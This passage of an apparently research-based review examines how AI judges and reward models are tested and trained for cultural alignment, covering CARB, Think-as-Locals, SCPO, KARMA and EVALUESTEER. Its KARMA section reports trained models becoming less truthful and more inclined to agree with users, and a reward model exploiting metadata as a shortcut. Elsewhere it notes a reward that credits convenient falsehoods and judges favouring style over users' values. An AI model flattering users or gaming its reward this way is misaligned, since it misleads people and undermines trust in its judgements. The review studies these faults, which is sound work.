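*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* argues that comparing models' answers with survey statistics is a misguided way to assess cultural alignment. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites research in which the values models expressed when probed only weakly matched their behaviour in situations where those values mattered.

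A model that judges conversation has a more definite task than one that answers a survey. It has to predict what local people would say about a particular turn, and the developer can check the prediction. Its judgements may still vary with the prompt, but the developer can measure this variation and average over several prompts.

Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the method for such checks in advance, which would stop a developer from trying ten prompts and reporting only the best result. They found that a few cultural dimensions poorly predict the rest, in survey data from both people and models. A model that judges refusals of food correctly may therefore still misread a silence.

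### When one model checks another

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often have a second model check the first. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 58% of the questions (0.7² + 0.3²). If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on all of them. High agreement may therefore mean that both models are accurate or that they make the same errors.

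In CARB, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write the questions, check the full set of items and mark trained chatbots' answers. GPT-4o was also one of the judges they ranked. If it was wrong about a Thai custom, the same error could affect the question, the check and the final mark.

Models can still save human raters some work. When two model judges disagree about a turn, at least one of them must be wrong, so a developer can send those turns to the raters. The raters also need a random sample of the turns on which the judges agree, because both judges may have made the same error.

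### Writing down the criteria first

One fault is that a model judge can react more to surface features than to the custom itself, as many did in CARB's perturbation tests. Zhang and colleagues address this with Think-as-Locals, which trains a judge to write down cultural criteria before it compares two answers. For the farewell present in the German office, a useful criterion would be that people open a present when they receive it.

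The training uses two rewards. One is +1 if the final verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other measures whether the written criteria made the right verdict more likely:

criteria reward = log P(right verdict, with the criteria) − log P(right verdict, without them)

If the verdict is longer than one token, the reward is an average over its tokens. Suppose the judge initially gives the right verdict a probability of 0.5. If good criteria raise this to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If bad criteria lower it to 0.3, the reward is −0.51.

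This reward doesn't depend on whether the criteria are true. A false account of German manners that happened to favour the right answer would get the same reward as an accurate one. People who know the culture would have to read the criteria to find such errors, but a bare score would give them nothing to check.

The method raised accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB:

| Model judge | Before | After |
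|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% | 84.3% |

The smallest of these judges scored slightly higher than the untrained Qwen3-235B, which got 76.0%. The trained judge also responded more to changes in the custom and less to surface changes.

However, most of the improvement may come from the training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, a rival method of similar size that also reasons before judging, on their data, and it reached 75.5%. That is only about three points below Think-as-Locals, which had improved Qwen2.5-7B by 16 points. This suggests that a developer with good local examples could get much of the benefit from an existing method. But like CARB as a whole, this result provides little evidence about Amharic.

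### Asking people in more countries

If a reward model's human raters all came from one country, better reasoning about their preferences won't reveal what other people prefer. Three datasets are attempts to collect preferences from a wider range of people.

PRISM (2024) recorded 1,500 people from 75 countries talking with language models and scoring the replies. Community Alignment (2025) contains nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. For CARE (2025), native speakers judged answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

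CARE reports that a modest number of native speakers' preference judgements improved models' cultural awareness more than a larger set of general preference data did. Models that already did better on cultural questions gained the most. This suggests that preference data work partly by bringing out what a model has already learnt, and that they may help less with cultures the pretraining data barely cover.

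The Community Alignment dataset addresses a different problem. Models' replies to the same prompt are often too similar to reveal how people's preferences differ. If two replies to the Iranian taxi driver both accept the free ride, even an Iranian rater can't teach the custom by choosing between them. The dataset therefore contains replies that models generated to be deliberately varied.

All three datasets record what people want from a chatbot, which may differ from what they expect of one another. A Mexican user who likes blunt advice from a chatbot might be offended by the same advice from a colleague.

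### Balancing a country against the average

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested what a reward model can learn from PRISM by training separate versions for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Its method, SCPO, addresses two faults. A general reward model may miss what is distinctive about a country, but one trained on a small national sample may learn that sample's extreme or careless answers.

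SCPO starts by scoring each pair of replies with a general reward model. It mostly discards the pairs on which that model already agrees with the country's raters, since they teach nothing new. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = e^((score of the preferred reply − score of the rejected reply) / β), up to a maximum of 1

The scores come from the general model, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. If β is 1, the weight is 0.61 when the general model scores the raters' choice half a point lower than the other reply, and 0.05 when it scores their choice three points lower.

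The table shows how often the reward models picked the reply that each country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| SCPO, weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
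| SCPO, filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The reported gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico with the older OpenAssistant model, compared with ordinary training on all the Mexican pairs. The average gain over ordinary training is about 1 point for that model and close to zero for the newer Tülu 3.

A second test compared the reward models' scores with national survey answers. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the average covers only four countries. Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because SCPO had not beaten ordinary training there.

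The weighting also treats small disagreements with the general model as cultural and large ones as probable errors or extreme views. This assumption is doubtful because a custom like taarof should produce large disagreements. If the general model strongly prefers the passenger who accepts the free ride, SCPO would give little weight to the judgements of Iranians who prefer the one who insists on paying.

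The method is cautious. On pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned OpenAssistant version matched the raters' choice only 29% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary training. Oh and colleagues regard a very high figure as a sign of bias, and they are right that some of the raters' choices must be mistakes. Still, a reward model that differs from local raters on most of these pairs has not learnt much about them.

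### Votes as a reward

Another possible fault is that reward models learn mainly whether an answer is helpful and seldom whether it suits the conversation. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tried to teach models what suits a conversation, using votes on about 400,000 English comments from 14,000 Reddit forums. They counted a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. They trained a reward model to predict this from the discussion, then used it to train six language models, once on ordinary chat and once on Reddit threads.

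All six models improved only slightly on a test of humour, scoring between 0.50 and 0.54 after training. The test contains equal numbers of jokes and other texts, so guessing would presumably score 0.50.

After training on ordinary chat, all six models scored lower on a test of truthfulness about common misconceptions. Three of the six improved when trained on Reddit threads, although Scott and Roberts describe the decline as consistent across all conditions. The decline on ordinary chat is more worrying because those models were never trained on Reddit text, so they must have learned the fault from the reward. A popular reply is not necessarily true, since voters may prefer a good joke to an accurate correction.

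KARMA also did not test cultural repair. Its reward model had no data on which forum a comment came from, so it could learn only what Reddit users like in general. When Scott and Roberts added the forum and the time of posting, the reward model predicted votes better, but the Falcon model trained with it became more toxic and more likely to agree with users than before training. Scott and Roberts suggest that the reward model had used the extra details as a shortcut. This experiment gives no reason to expect that Reddit's votes would teach a model about Ethiopian humour, though votes from an Ethiopian forum might.

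### Telling the judge whose standards to use

The easiest repair is to describe the people concerned in the prompt. This addresses cases where a model has relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. It worked for some chatbots but seems to help reward models less.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. Each prompt identified a group with a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the group's defining trait. All three methods had very small effects, and most models matched the group's opinions better when the prompt didn't identify the group. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier and the groups were mostly American, so newer judges might respond better to prompts that identify a foreign culture.

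Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave judges much more detail. They built 288 user profiles by combining real answers to the World Values Survey with style preferences, such as for warm or cold replies. A judge had to choose which of two replies the user would prefer.

With the full profile of about 200 statements about values, the best judge was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. Part of that gap exists because the researchers kept only items that GPT-4.1 answered correctly when it saw just the relevant facts. Still, the result suggests that judges have trouble finding the one fact that matters in a long description. A developer would probably do better to state the custom at issue than to paste in a guide to Iranian culture. But someone has to know which custom is at issue, and it may change from turn to turn in a 30-minute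 conversation.

When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, all six judges more often chose the reply in the preferred style, by an average of 33 percentage points. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with equally short descriptions of values and style. Judgements of conversation carry the same danger, as in the farewell present example, where warm wording can outweigh the wrong action.

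Prompts can work better when developers optimise them. Khan and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from those of people in the country they were told to represent. With a hand-written prompt, the average distance was 6.1 times the distance between human answers from different countries. An automatically optimised prompt with examples reduced this to 1.9 times. Even the lower figure may exaggerate the failure, because the human figures are presumably national averages, and one French person's answers would also differ from the French average.

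### When a culture's name becomes a stereotype

Naming a culture in the prompt can make a model's judgements more accurate on average but less fair to some members of that culture. Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical Iranian hosts, 80 expect guests to refuse at first, as is customary in taarof, and 20 dislike the ritual. A model that applies American manners to everyone judges only those 20 correctly. If the prompt says "Iran" and the model then applies taarof to everyone, it judges the 80 correctly but misjudges the 20 it previously got right.

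The evidence is mixed on how often naming a group makes stereotyping worse. Elle found that describing the group made two of five reward models more likely to reward stereotyped text, made one less likely to, and hardly changed the other two. In the earlier tests of chatbots, naming a country improved many answers but also made short stories more alike and more stereotyped.

A stereotype in a training reward can do more harm than one in a single answer. A chatbot can adjust if a user says she dislikes taarof. But if training has made the ritual reply more likely for every Iranian, each user who dislikes it has to object separately. Detailed personal profiles might avoid this, but the developer would have to collect and store facts about users' religion and politics, with their consent.

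Naming the culture in the prompt seems better, on balance, than letting the judge apply another country's customs. But the prompt should describe the custom as common, not universal, and instruct the judge to look for evidence for or against it in the conversation. The listener's next turn is often the best evidence, and facial or vocal cues can add to it if the judge interprets them correctly. The developer should also report accuracy separately for raters who don't follow the majority custom, because the overall average would not show how accuracy changed for them.

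### From single replies to whole conversations

LLM-GELI's judge has to divide one rating among about 80 turns. None of these repairs was tested on that task, and few were tested on long conversations of any kind.

| Repair or test | What the model judged |
|---|---|
| Think-as-Locals | Answers to single questions |
| SCPO | Pairs of replies taken from PRISM's longer conversations |
| KARMA | A Reddit comment, with the post and nearby comments as context |
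| Steering in *Reward Model Perspectives* | Answers to survey questions and short texts |
| Steering in *EVALUESTEER* | Pairs of replies to single prompts |

SCPO and KARMA come closest, because their data include real exchanges. But SCPO's accuracy was measured on choosing between two replies, and Scott and Roberts tested their trained models on short texts. The taarof training and CRISP's gains also came from single scenes.

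A repair that works on single replies could fail over a half-hour conversation. A judge may correctly interpret a guest's first refusal as politeness, but interpret the third the same way when the guest means it. It may also credit a good conversation to its warmest turn instead of the turn that made it good. Researchers could test this by asking listeners to go back through a recording and mark the turns that pleased or annoyed them, then comparing those marks with the judge's rewards before and after each repair.
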